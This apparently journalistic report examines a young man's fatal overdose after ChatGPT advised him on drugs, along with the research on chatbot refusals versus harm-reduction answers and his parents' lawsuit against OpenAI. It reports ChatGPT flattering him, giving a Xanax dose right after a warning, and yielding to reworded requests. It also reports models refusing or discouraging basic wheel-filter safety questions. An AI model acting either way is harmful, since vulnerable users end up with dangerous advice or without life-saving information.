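Even a low error rate can be a problem for someone who asks often. Suppose a tenth of Nelson's 1,400 messages a month, or 140, were about drugs, and ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to 1% of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in a month would be 1 − 0.99^140, or about 76%. In a real conversation they would not be independent, because one bad answer can make the next more likely.

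Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it gives advice. A test based on Nelson's case could start with a question about nausea and reveal the alcohol use only if the model asked. Researchers could run it with and without a saved note about an earlier overdose, and measure how often the model asked about alcohol, whether it used the note, and whether it suggested a dose before it received the answer.

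OpenAI has begun similar tests of longer conversations. The GPT-6 Astra report describes difficult conversations in which the danger is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI found that Astra handled them significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested Astra both alone and with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. These tests cover self-harm and violence, and a conversation like Nelson's would not clearly fit either category.

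## Whether a chatbot should refuse drug questions or give harm-reduction advice

Nelson's parents want a court to make ChatGPT refuse questions about illicit drugs. Many harm-reduction workers argue that people who will take a drug anyway are safer with accurate information. A compromise is for the chatbot to refuse to give doses or help with dangerous combinations, but still explain the risks, the signs of an overdose and where to get help. Hardly anyone defends the Xanax dose that ChatGPT suggested to Nelson, so the dispute is mainly about what it should have told him instead.

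### The case for refusal

In the complaint, the plaintiffs ask for hard-coded refusals, which are fixed rules that a user cannot talk the chatbot out of. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT would have to refuse questions about illicit drugs, give comprehensive safety warnings, and automatically end conversations during a medical crisis. Daily Journal says the plaintiffs want automatic shutdowns for conversations about illicit drug use and hard-coded refusals for "dangerous medical advice". A ban on the whole subject might stop ChatGPT from explaining why two drugs are unsafe together, which a ban on dangerous advice would still allow.

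Nelson's chat logs are good evidence for a strict rule against answering drug questions. When ChatGPT refused, he got no dosing advice and left. Once it had begun to discuss drugs with him, he could sometimes get practical help by asking again or describing the amount in milder terms. A fixed refusal leaves less room for that kind of bargaining. It is also hard to mistake for approval, unlike a warning followed by dosing advice.

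Critics also doubt that a general chatbot can learn to make finer distinctions. Rob Eleveld runs the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. He told SFGATE there was "zero chance" that models trained on the whole internet could ever be safe on such questions, because so much of that material is false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that developers can push a model in a certain direction but cannot yet identify why it failed. If that is right, OpenAI cannot promise that a model trained to explain risks will never suggest a dose.

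In the HRIPBench tests, access to vetted harm-reduction sources raised the best model's accuracy on yes-or-no safety questions to about 95%, so "zero chance" is too strong if it means that better information makes no difference. But an error rate of about one in twenty is still high when a wrong answer can kill someone. Eleveld does not oppose all health chatbots, but he wants them to need a licence, use only vetted information and decline questions they lack good information on.

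A hard-coded refusal also depends on detecting the questions it is meant to stop. Kratom was legal under federal law, Xanax is a prescription medicine, and Nelson's last question was about nausea, so a filter for illicit drugs could easily have missed it. A filter broad enough to catch it might also block a patient with a Xanax prescription who asks whether it is safe to take kratom as well, and who needs to be told that it is not.

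### The case for answering

Triguero Roura and Mauro (2026), in *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults*, surveyed 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 and found that 32.3% had used generative AI for information about substance use. About half of those users said they hardly ever did so. Among the users, 92.8% had asked about consequences, such as the risks, and 48.6% had asked about the substances themselves, including dosage. The participants came from a paid online panel, so the survey may overestimate how common this use is. It still suggests that refusing all drug questions would block many from people trying to find out what could go wrong.

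Some of these people have few other places to ask. *Time for a chat*, a Drink and Drugs News article by the makers of a British drug chatbot, describes stigma, shame and fear of being judged or criminalised as barriers to using drug services. Brenda Curtis, an addiction researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, told Filter that chatbots are accessible, cheap and anonymous, which matters for stigmatised subjects. Rhana Hashemi, who founded the drug education group Know Drugs, told Virdi that when institutions fail to offer credible information, "young people still go looking".

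Refusals can withhold information that prevents harm. In July 2025, less than two months after Nelson died, Choo, Smith and colleagues asked four chatbots 12 questions about wheel filters (*Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, 2026). These small devices reduce infections by removing particles and bacteria from drugs that people inject. The researchers, who included addiction specialists, scored the answers against advice from established harm-reduction services.

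GPT-4o, the model Nelson had used, earned 77% of the available points, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 87%. Llama 4 and a model based on DeepSeek R1 refused to answer the basic question of how to use a filter, and scored 18% and 22%. The DeepSeek model also discouraged people from using filters, which could lead someone to inject without one. GPT-4o made mistakes too, including wrong advice about equipment, but it directed users to local services.

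Choo and colleagues used new accounts and asked no follow-up questions. Their questions had fairly settled answers that apply to almost everyone, but the right answer to Nelson's question depended on what he had already taken. GPT-4o's good score on filters is therefore weak evidence that it could advise him safely.

Wang and colleagues, who created HRIPBench, count refusals as failures and warn that safety rules can censor vital information for people who use drugs. But after measuring how often models got amounts and timings wrong, they concluded that the use of chatbots to provide this information should be "cautiously constrained".

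### Five principles for targeted refusal

A 2026 legal proposal tries to resolve this conflict by applying the duties of pharmacists to chatbots. American courts have in some cases expected pharmacists to warn patients about dangers they know of and to decline clearly dangerous requests while continuing to serve the patient. The proposal turns these duties into five principles for chatbots and uses Nelson's last question as its example.

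| Principle | Answer that follows it | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests with an acute risk, such as help with a dangerous combination | Decline to give a dose of Xanax | Warned him, then suggested a dose |
| Give accurate information about the drugs | Explain that kratom and Xanax strengthen each other's effects, and that nausea may be a sign of a slowing nervous system | Told him Xanax could "smooth out the tail end of the high" |
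| Warn without judging and point to help | Warn about slowed breathing and give contacts for poison control and a federal treatment agency | Offered to "troubleshoot further" |
| Keep only the data needed for immediate safety | Use the kratom dose he had just reported without storing it indefinitely | Already had saved notes on his drug use |
| Be open about the chatbot's limits | Tell him that an AI cannot assess his condition | Included no such statement in the published parts |

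The proposal's sample answer does not address data, so the entry on data applies the principle instead. OpenAI's newer training method, safe completions, aims for a similar mix of refusal and help.

The proposed answer is much safer than the one Nelson received. It leaves out the dose, explains why he should worry about his breathing, and gives him someone to call. But it includes no question about whether he has been drinking or has taken 7-OH. It also needs to explain when to use each contact. A treatment agency can help someone find care later, a poison centre can advise someone who is awake that night, and anyone who is struggling to breathe or hard to wake needs 911.

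Kratom often causes nausea without endangering breathing, and Nelson may have known that from experience. If ChatGPT had presented nausea as a sign of danger, he might have dismissed the whole warning. ChatGPT would have been more convincing if it had said that nausea is common, but that adding a sedative could stop his breathing and make vomiting more dangerous.

Nelson also knew that he was talking to an AI but, by his mother's account, mistakenly thought it "had to be right". Such trust may not be unusual. When Triguero Roura and Mauro surveyed people who had used AI for information about substances, respondents rated their trust in it at an average of 3.66 out of 5 on that subject and 3.51 in general. A plain statement that ChatGPT could not tell what Nelson had taken or how well he was breathing would probably have helped him more than a reminder that it was software.

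The proposal's first principle, that chatbots should decline advice about "explicitly contraindicated combinations", is the hardest to apply. These are combinations that official guidance says people should not take together. Kratom has no approved drug label, so a model that relied only on drug labels could miss the mixture that killed Nelson. It would need a rule covering any combination of depressants, including those sold as supplements.

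A targeted refusal must also last longer than one reply. Nelson might have answered the proposed warning by saying he had taken less kratom than he first said, much as he replaced "high dose" with "moderate amount" when he asked about Xanax and cannabis. In Jamil and Schmitt's experiment, most conversations that began with a safe reply later contained an unsafe one. That is a good reason to enforce a ban on giving doses with separate software instead of relying on the model.

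### What drug services do differently

When Nelson planned to take more cough syrup, ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts". Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded Rebel Harm Reduction, told Virdi it was "a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give people dosing advice". Kellye also rejected the idea that the workers' job is to talk people out of taking a drug.

Most established harm-reduction measures protect people without increasing what they take. A clean syringe reduces the risk of infection whatever drug it contains, and naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose even if the person lied about the dose. Recommending a dose of Xanax is different because it gives someone a reason to take another depressant. Such advice is safe only if the adviser knows what else is in the person's body, which ChatGPT did not know.

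However, the line between harm reduction and dosing advice is less clear online than Kellye suggests. Some harm-reduction websites publish typical dose ranges, and Wang and colleagues drew some of their test questions from such material. A general range can help someone notice that they are about to take far too much, but they still have to decide whether it applies to them, and a good page will warn about combining drugs. ChatGPT told one person who had already taken a large amount of kratom what to take next, which made the suggested dose look tailored to his condition.

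A worker who meets someone regularly may also notice changes that the person does not mention. Joshua White, founder of the Fireside Project, a support line for people using psychedelics, said that validation can be part of harm reduction but is sometimes dangerous, and that a human can sense when. Kellye believes that a bond with a peer worker over those eighteen months could have saved Nelson's life, which is plausible but impossible to test. Nelson already had close friends, and one was typing for him during the emergency of 17 May, though a trained worker might have known better what to do.

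### Chatbots built for drug questions

Some harm-reduction groups have built their own chatbots instead of relying on ChatGPT. The British charity Cranstoun developed Drugbot with a company called Substancy. Drugbot draws on a limited set of chosen sources, and its developers tested more than 20,000 messages, according to TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?*. It avoids questions about buying or making drugs and does not independently recommend medications, Filter reports. Paige Hoe of Cranstoun described it as "the doorway, not the destination", and it directs people to human help if it detects signs of overdose risk. The Australian Alcohol and Drug Foundation's chatbot, dib, uses only the foundation's website.

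In *Curated, Not Scraped*, Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano, who work for Substancy, argue that general chatbots should not be used as ready-made harm-reduction tools. They call for systems with approved sources, known exclusions and a clear way to refer people to human help. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Eleveld wants something similar. People who favour giving drug information and people who favour refusal can therefore agree that ChatGPT was the wrong product for Nelson's questions. If so, a sensible rule might be for ChatGPT to decline detailed questions, give urgent warnings and refer users to a better service.

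These tools still have weaknesses. Drugbot's sources include Wikipedia and a crowdsourced site about psychoactive drugs, so a doctor has not necessarily checked its "curated" text. Toxibot, an Argentine WhatsApp service, lets users question a version of ChatGPT that its makers have adapted for harm reduction. They warn that this feature is experimental and that they do not control its replies. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told Filter that such systems need "discreet human vetting" and should involve people who use drugs at every stage.

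It is also unclear whether these tools reduce overdoses. de Vries and Schaub (2026) reviewed research on language models and addiction in *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* and were not aware of any study evaluating such models as dedicated harm-reduction tools within addiction care. They cite a review in which chatbots helped people reduce their substance use, but most of those chatbots followed fixed scripts. A scripted chatbot cannot drift towards "full trippy mode" after nine hours, so those results are weak evidence that a freely generating model would be safe.

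### What happens after a refusal

Supporters of open information often cite the success of syringe exchanges and naloxone. Research has linked laws that widen access to naloxone with 9 to 11% fewer opioid-related deaths, and studies of syringe exchanges generally find that they do not increase drug use. This is good evidence that helping people who use drugs need not encourage drug use. But those programmes hand out equipment or medicine, often through trained staff, so their success does not show that dosing advice by text is safe, or that a chatbot's enthusiasm has no effect on what people take.

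The other main argument is that refusals push people towards forums and friends. According to the legal proposal, no published study had measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go afterwards, or whether they end up better or worse off. More recent research adds some background but does not track what happens to people after a refusal.

Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 gave a valid response to nearly every question in their main test, and GPT-4o-mini to 99.8%. The lowest rate among the 11 models was 88.5%, and many of that model's failures were empty replies rather than explicit refusals. However, the researchers had told the models what kind of question to expect and how to answer. The instructions for yes-or-no questions, for example, described the subject as harm reduction. Models might refuse more often when someone just asks how to get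 high, as the two refusals of the question about wheel filters suggest.

Refusals frustrate people. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants judged a series of answers from an AI system. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining refusals made them more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. These results make it more plausible that someone would look elsewhere after a refusal, but the experiment used general knowledge questions and did not track what people did next. The results also suggest that a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings will have a reason to make it refuse less.

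In the survey of young adults, 92.8% of those who had used AI for information about substances had also searched for it on Google, compared with about 41% (274 of 674) of the other respondents. This suggests that chatbots add to other sources more often than they replace them, and that a refusal would return most users to a source they already use. But the survey did not record whether they searched before or after using AI, or what they found.

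Other sources of drug advice are not necessarily worse than a chatbot. Wang points out in *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities* that online communities give patchy coverage and that delays can be fatal. But on a forum, other members can dispute a dangerous answer and describe what happened to them. The editor of Bluelight, a harm-reduction forum, told TalkingDrugs that AI cannot replace community knowledge. ChatGPT's cough syrup advice used the word "plateaus", which SFGATE notes is common on Reddit. Nelson might have found much the same information there, but from strangers who had not spent the night encouraging him, as ChatGPT had by telling him it was "here for it".

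OpenAI could use its own records to measure how often people reword a drug question after a refusal, leave the chat or come back later, and to compare replies that only refuse with replies that also explain the risks. Finding out whether users were safer would require volunteers who agreed to report what they took and what happened to them. Without such evidence, the concern that refusals send people to other sources is reasonable, but it is a weak basis for telling someone what dose to take.

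### The refusal of November 2023

Both sides can support their case with ChatGPT's first known refusal, when it declined to tell Nelson how much kratom would give him a strong high and referred him to a healthcare professional.

Someone who favours refusal would say the safeguard worked, because ChatGPT gave him no amount, did not argue and did not keep him talking. The known harm came much later, when it was answering his questions. If it had kept refusing, he could not have built up eighteen months of trust in its drug advice.

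Someone who favours answering would see the same exchange as a missed opportunity. Nelson had said he wanted to avoid an overdose, and his reply, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," suggests he still meant to take the kratom. ChatGPT refused without warning him about alcohol or Xanax. The refusal did not end his interest, and by January he was asking ChatGPT about combining substances.

The public record does not show whether Nelson took kratom that day, how much he took or where he looked next. He may have gone to a forum, asked a friend or given up. The refusal did not stop him from asking in the long run, but the exchange does not show that it made him less safe.

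A targeted refusal would also have withheld the amount, since nobody knows a safe dose of kratom that gives a strong high. But it could have added two sentences about drug combinations and the signs of an overdose. That would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, and there is no good reason to think it would have made Nelson more likely to take the drug. It is less clear whether a model that gave him this information in 2023 would have been easier to persuade in 2025.

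### Screening questions and emergencies

Asking about alcohol before answering would have fixed an obvious fault in ChatGPT's last reply, but giving a dose only to people who say they have not been drinking could teach users to say so. People who are drunk may also forget how much they have had. It would be safer for a chatbot to use the answers only to increase caution. ChatGPT should not have given Nelson a dose even if he had drunk nothing, and if he had said he had been drinking, it should have told him to call for advice at once and not to stay alone.

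The chatbot should also give the warning before it asks questions. Nelson closed the browser tab seconds after ChatGPT first refused him, and a very drowsy user may never send a second message.

Automatically ending a conversation is a riskier safeguard during an emergency. It would have prevented much of the harm on 17 May, when ChatGPT went on to give Nelson tips on making Xanax feel stronger. But if ChatGPT had ended the conversation as soon as his friend reported the overdose, the friend could not have asked it what to do if Nelson stopped responding. A 911 dispatcher could answer that much better, so ending the conversation would be less harmful if clear emergency instructions stayed on the screen. It would be better for ChatGPT to keep answering questions about the emergency and refuse all others about the drug.

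Giving people a phone number is also only a start. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user mentioned thoughts of suicide and then declined every suggestion to seek outside help. All 17 chatbots recommended help at first, but after a single rejection, eight stopped doing so in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

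Repeating the advice to get help was not enough either, since only 2% of the 8,818 later replies that did so asked what was stopping the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in fewer than 1% of its replies. The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest more often presented themselves as the user's source of support.

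Nepal and colleagues did not test drug questions, and they used the models without the extra instructions and filters that a consumer app may have. Still, their results show a gap in the proposal's principle of pointing people to help. In November 2023, Nelson turned down a referral to a professional. Someone might have asked whether he was worried about the cost, his parents finding out or a doctor judging him. Each worry needs a different answer, and a free, confidential call to a poison centre is one example.

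### Age and privacy

Special rules for minors would not have protected Nelson, who was 18 when he asked his first reported drug question. They could protect others, and the case for withholding dosing information is stronger when the user is 13. Refusing to give minors any drug advice is harder to justify. Hashemi, whose research focuses on teenagers, argues that young people "deserve honest, credible information about safety". A teenager whose friend will not wake up needs the same emergency advice as an adult. Giving that advice to everyone would also make it less important for a chatbot to guess the user's age correctly.

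Privacy concerns make several of these safeguards harder to use. De Vries and Schaub point out that revealing drug use can affect someone's job, insurance, parental rights or legal position, and that users often do not know whether a company stores or shares their chats. Each screening question requires users to disclose more about their drug use, and people who fear a permanent record may lie or stay away.

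The proposal would keep only what immediate safety requires and avoid storing conversations indefinitely for use in lawsuits. But it also calls for a chatbot to recognise a pattern of rising risk, which is impossible if no information carries over between conversations. A temporary note, like those in OpenAI's later safety summaries, could have carried the overdose report of 17 May into Nelson's last conversation without creating a lasting profile of his drug use.

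Deleting conversations would have a drawback too. Nelson's mother learned what ChatGPT had told him because the logs were still in his account. If the system had erased them after each chat, the toxicology report would still have listed the three drugs, but his family would probably never have known about the advice. Letting users keep their own copies while the company held much less would protect privacy better and still leave a record for families. It would not have kept Nelson's conversations from his mother, who told SFGATE that he would have hated her reading them.

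## What the parents' lawsuit claims and what it must prove

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott filed Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 May 2026. To win damages, they must show that OpenAI supplied a defective product or acted carelessly, and that this helped cause Nelson's death. The published evidence supports the claim of a defect or carelessness better than the claim of causation. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling or trial date.

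### The parties and the nine claims

The parents are suing four OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive. One of the companies, OpenAI Group PBC, was formed five months after Nelson died. According to PPC Land, the parents named it as the successor to the companies that ran ChatGPT in 2025.

PPC Land lists nine causes of action, the separate legal grounds on which the parents are suing.

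| Claims | What the parents broadly have to show |
|---|---|
| Strict product liability: defective design, failure to warn | ChatGPT was defective or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the death, whether or not OpenAI was careless |
| Negligence: design, failure to warn, practising medicine without a licence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care, and this caused the death |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI did business in an unlawful, unfair or misleading way that cost the plaintiffs money or property |
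| Negligent undertaking, against Altman only | Altman personally took on a responsibility for safety and handled it carelessly |
| Wrongful death and a survival action | At least one of the claims about OpenAI's conduct succeeds |

A wrongful death claim compensates relatives for their own loss, while a survival action continues claims that Nelson could have brought if he had lived. In California, punitive damages are normally available only in the survival action, and they require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard of proof than for the other claims. Scott, Nelson's stepfather, may have difficulty bringing a wrongful death claim because the statute does not ordinarily cover stepparents who have not adopted the child.

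To hold Altman liable, the parents need evidence of what he did himself, because a chief executive is not liable for everything a company does. They rely on the allegation that he cut short GPT-4o's safety testing, but that is hard to connect to a reply ChatGPT gave a year later.

### The request to pause ChatGPT Health

The parents want compensatory and punitive damages, and court orders that would change how ChatGPT handles drug questions and medical emergencies. They also want the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent third parties certify that it is safe. In Tech Justice Law's press release, their lawyer Meetali Jain called for "rigorous scientific testing and independent oversight."

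Nelson never used ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched seven months after he died. The parents cite the triage study, in which ChatGPT Health underestimated some emergencies, and OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. This evidence is a good reason for a regulator to examine ChatGPT Health, but it may not entitle these plaintiffs to a court order, because Nelson used a different service that ran on an older model. The Unfair Competition Law allows judges to stop harmful business practices, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

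### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Even a careful manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product, while a service provider is normally liable only for careless work. OpenAI has argued in related cases that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The parents can reply that OpenAI designed one model, supplied it to hundreds of millions of people and could change it for all of them at once, much as a manufacturer does. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT has no physical form and generates a new answer for each user. The parents' emphasis on personalised advice helps OpenAI slightly, because doctors and other service providers sell that kind of advice.

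Garcia v. Character Technologies is the best-known ruling on this question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and it does not bind a court in California.

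Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas in it is hard to apply to Nelson's case. The lack of a reliable block on dosing advice, the saved memory and the small context window are all matters of design. But according to the parents, they harmed Nelson through the content of ChatGPT's replies, which is closer to the ideas in the app.

An older case about a mushroom guide is less favourable to the parents. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people had relied on the guide, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools. OpenAI had much more control over ChatGPT than the publisher had over the guide, which it had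 not written. ChatGPT also told Nelson what to take for symptoms he had just described, which a book cannot do.

If OpenAI wins this argument, the parents can still pursue their negligence claims. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge handling lawsuits against social media companies rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue.

### What makes a design defective

California has two tests for a defective design, and plaintiffs need to meet only one. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would reasonably expect. Under the risk-benefit test, if the plaintiffs show that the design helped cause the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the family of Zane Shamblin, another ChatGPT user who died, relies on both tests in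 a lawsuit over GPT-4o. Two of the groups representing Nelson's parents also brought that case, so they will probably use both tests here.

Nelson believed that ChatGPT "had to be right", but the consumer expectations test covers only what an ordinary user would expect, and most adults probably know that chatbots make mistakes. Even so, they would hardly expect one to warn them about mixing two drugs and then suggest a dose. OpenAI can object that courts reserve this test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience, and that judging a language model takes experts.

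Under the risk-benefit test, a jury considers how severe and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost and how it would have made the product worse for users. ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 and 2024 are some evidence that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o more cautious. GPT-5 is better evidence, because it came out ten weeks after Nelson died. Its error rate in OpenAI's tests of urgent health questions was less than a tenth of GPT-4o's.

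Whether the jury hears about GPT-5 may depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. Courts normally don't let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because this could discourage companies from making them. But in Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability, which covers products. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's response to the lawsuit could help the parents. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's current safeguards "guide users to real-world help", which suggests that a safer design was possible.

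OpenAI will probably argue that refusing drug questions also has drawbacks, since many people ask such questions to learn about risks. That is a reasonable objection to blocking the whole subject, but a weak one to a narrower safeguard that stops ChatGPT from suggesting a depressant to someone who has just reported a large dose of kratom. The parents would therefore have a better chance of proving a defect if they proposed that safeguard as the safer design, instead of the broad refusals they want the court to order.

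### What warning OpenAI owed

The failure-to-warn claims cover what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT as well as what ChatGPT told Nelson about drugs. Under strict liability, a company must warn of dangers that it knew about or that experts could have known about at the time, unless the dangers are obvious.

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. The notice does not mention that ChatGPT may suggest a drug right after warning against it, or that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem with long conversations in August 2025, almost three months after Nelson died, so the parents need internal documents or research showing that OpenAI knew, or could have known, earlier. They have better evidence that OpenAI knew about sycophancy, because it wrote about the dangers on 2 May 2025. But a post on a company website does not effectively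 warn users, because most of them will never read it.

The parents must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. They thought ChatGPT was an advanced search engine, so a clear warning might have led them to talk to Nelson about it. But he was an adult throughout the drug conversations and could have ignored them and the warning.

### Whether the answers caused his death

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The conduct does not have to be the only cause, but it must be more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The parents have to prove that their account is more likely true than not.

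Nelson's parents claim that he would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming, CBS News reports. The amount of Xanax he took is important to this claim, but press accounts do not establish it. If he took only the dose ChatGPT suggested, the connection to its reply is strong, but OpenAI can argue that so little Xanax added little to the effects of the alcohol and kratom. If he took much more, Xanax probably contributed more to his death, but he also went well beyond what ChatGPT had suggested.

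OpenAI can also say that ChatGPT told Nelson not to take Xanax if he had been drinking. The parents can answer that it suggested a dose without asking whether he had.

Another difficulty is that Nelson raised the idea of Xanax himself that night and might have taken it whatever ChatGPT replied. The parents have a better argument if they also rely on ChatGPT's earlier replies. On 17 May, ChatGPT claimed that Xanax could ease nausea from kratom. If Nelson first got the idea from that claim, ChatGPT contributed to his decision, even if he would have taken Xanax two weeks later without asking again.

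The parents can also argue that a good answer would have saved him. Nelson had gone to a clinic with his mother only hours earlier, so he might well have listened if ChatGPT had told him to wake someone or call a poison centre. But he had dismissed its referral to a professional in November 2023.

Nelson's choice to take drugs does not defeat the case by itself. California juries divide responsibility by percentage and reduce the damages accordingly, even in product liability cases. If a jury put the loss at $5 million and assigned Nelson 60% of the responsibility and OpenAI 40%, the damages would fall to $2 million. OpenAI could argue that his choice was the only real cause. That is harder to accept when someone asks whether to take a drug, gets a recommended dose and takes it, because an adviser should expect people to follow its advice.

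OpenAI may describe Nelson's rewording of questions as misuse. Misuse rules out a product liability claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI did foresee rewording, since its Model Spec of February 2025 discussed users who do it. In the published excerpts, Nelson also did not reword his question about nausea, and ChatGPT gave him a dose the first time he asked.

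### OpenAI's response and its defences in other cases

OpenAI's public reply to the lawsuit contains no detailed legal defence. But the company told Bloomberg Law that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, which could support an argument that Nelson should not have relied on its answers.

OpenAI has given more detail in other cases. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, it told the court in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use. Under those terms, users under 18 needed a parent's permission, and users could not bypass safeguards and should not treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

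The age rule in OpenAI's terms would not help the company against Nelson's parents, but the rule about relying on answers could, because Nelson trusted ChatGPT so much. Still, California courts seldom let a company avoid strict liability for physical injuries through standard terms. A jury could also find it reasonable to rely on a chatbot that gave such specific answers about drugs. The terms are more likely to reduce the damages than to end the case.

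OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. This argument would be less convincing in Nelson's case, because he was the person at risk and had described his drug use to ChatGPT for months. ChatGPT's saved notes recorded a substance abuse problem, and his friend had reported an overdose to it two weeks earlier. OpenAI could reply that having information in a user's account does not mean its staff knew it, but OpenAI designed the system that stored and used that information.

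### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI's main defence against Garcia was that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, rules out lawsuits over harmful speech. In a court filing quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case to earlier failed lawsuits over music, films, television and video games. This defence could be stronger than arguing that ChatGPT is a service, because it could also block negligence claims.

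Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, and noted that the companies had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. Conway did not rule out a different conclusion later.

A suggested dose for one person also differs from a song. Courts have long held doctors and pharmacists liable for careless advice, even though advice is speech. The free speech argument is stronger against the parents' request that ChatGPT refuse questions about illicit drugs. In Conant v. Walters (2002), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected doctors who recommended marijuana to patients, but not doctors who helped patients obtain it. A court order that stopped ChatGPT from explaining the risks of an illegal drug would restrict much more speech than an award of damages for one dangerous reply.

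Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, so people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. OpenAI's own model generated the reply about Xanax, so Section 230 probably does not apply. Anderson v. TikTok (2024) supports this view, because a federal appeals court held that TikTok could be liable for its own recommendations even though other people had made the videos.

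Relying on the TikTok case is risky for the parents. The court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company from claims over them. If ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own speech, OpenAI has a better claim to First Amendment protection.

### The comparison with pharmacists

Pharmacy law could help a court decide how much care OpenAI owed Nelson, although none of the nine claims rests directly on it. The legal proposal to hold chatbots to pharmacists' duties relies mainly on four state cases.

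In Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy (Pennsylvania, 1986), a patient got a migraine medicine with instructions to use it every four hours but no maximum dose. She used too much and suffered toxic effects. The jury put 65% of the fault on the pharmacy, and the court held that the pharmacist should have checked that she understood the limit or contacted the doctor.

Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores (Illinois, 2002) concerned a woman whose pharmacy had recorded her allergy to a group of painkillers. When she brought in a prescription for one of them, the pharmacy's computer flagged the danger, but the pharmacist overrode the alert without telling her or her doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty to warn, partly because a phone call would have taken little effort.

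In Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin (Indiana, 1994), the court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it unreasonably fast. In Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy (Massachusetts, 2002), the pharmacy gave a patient a short list of a drug's side effects that left out a serious one. The court upheld the patient's $357,000 verdict, holding that a pharmacy that chooses to provide such information can take on a duty to make it complete.

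Cottam fits Nelson's last exchange best. OpenAI did not have to let ChatGPT advise people about drugs, but ChatGPT gave him a partial warning and then a dosage. Happel is also close, because Nelson had just said he had taken 15 grams of kratom and a proper warning would have taken almost no effort.

The comparison has weaknesses. These courts applied the laws of other states to licensed professionals who sold prescription medicines. A pharmacist can withhold a drug from a customer, which was central to Hooks, but ChatGPT supplied nothing and could not stop Nelson from taking pills he already had. It also had only his own account to rely on, without a pharmacy's records of what it had dispensed. The duty in Happel was narrow because the pharmacy knew of a particular allergy, so the case does not support a general duty to assess everyone who asks about a drug.

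Most of these differences are reasons for ChatGPT to be more cautious than a pharmacist. If it could not check what Nelson had taken, it had less basis for recommending anything. Its lack of a licence is harder for the parents to overcome, because the law expects professional skill from pharmacists in return for the right to practise, and OpenAI can say it never claimed to offer that skill.

### Practising medicine without a licence

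The parents also claim that ChatGPT's dosing recommendations amounted to practising medicine without a licence. California makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to diagnose, treat or prescribe for an illness. The parents can base a negligence claim on this law because a court can presume that someone was negligent if they broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

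ChatGPT's last known reply resembled treatment because it named a prescription drug, an amount and the circumstances in which to take it. OpenAI can argue that books and websites also publish doses, and that nobody could use the reply to get Xanax from a pharmacy. But the reply was much more personal than a book or website.

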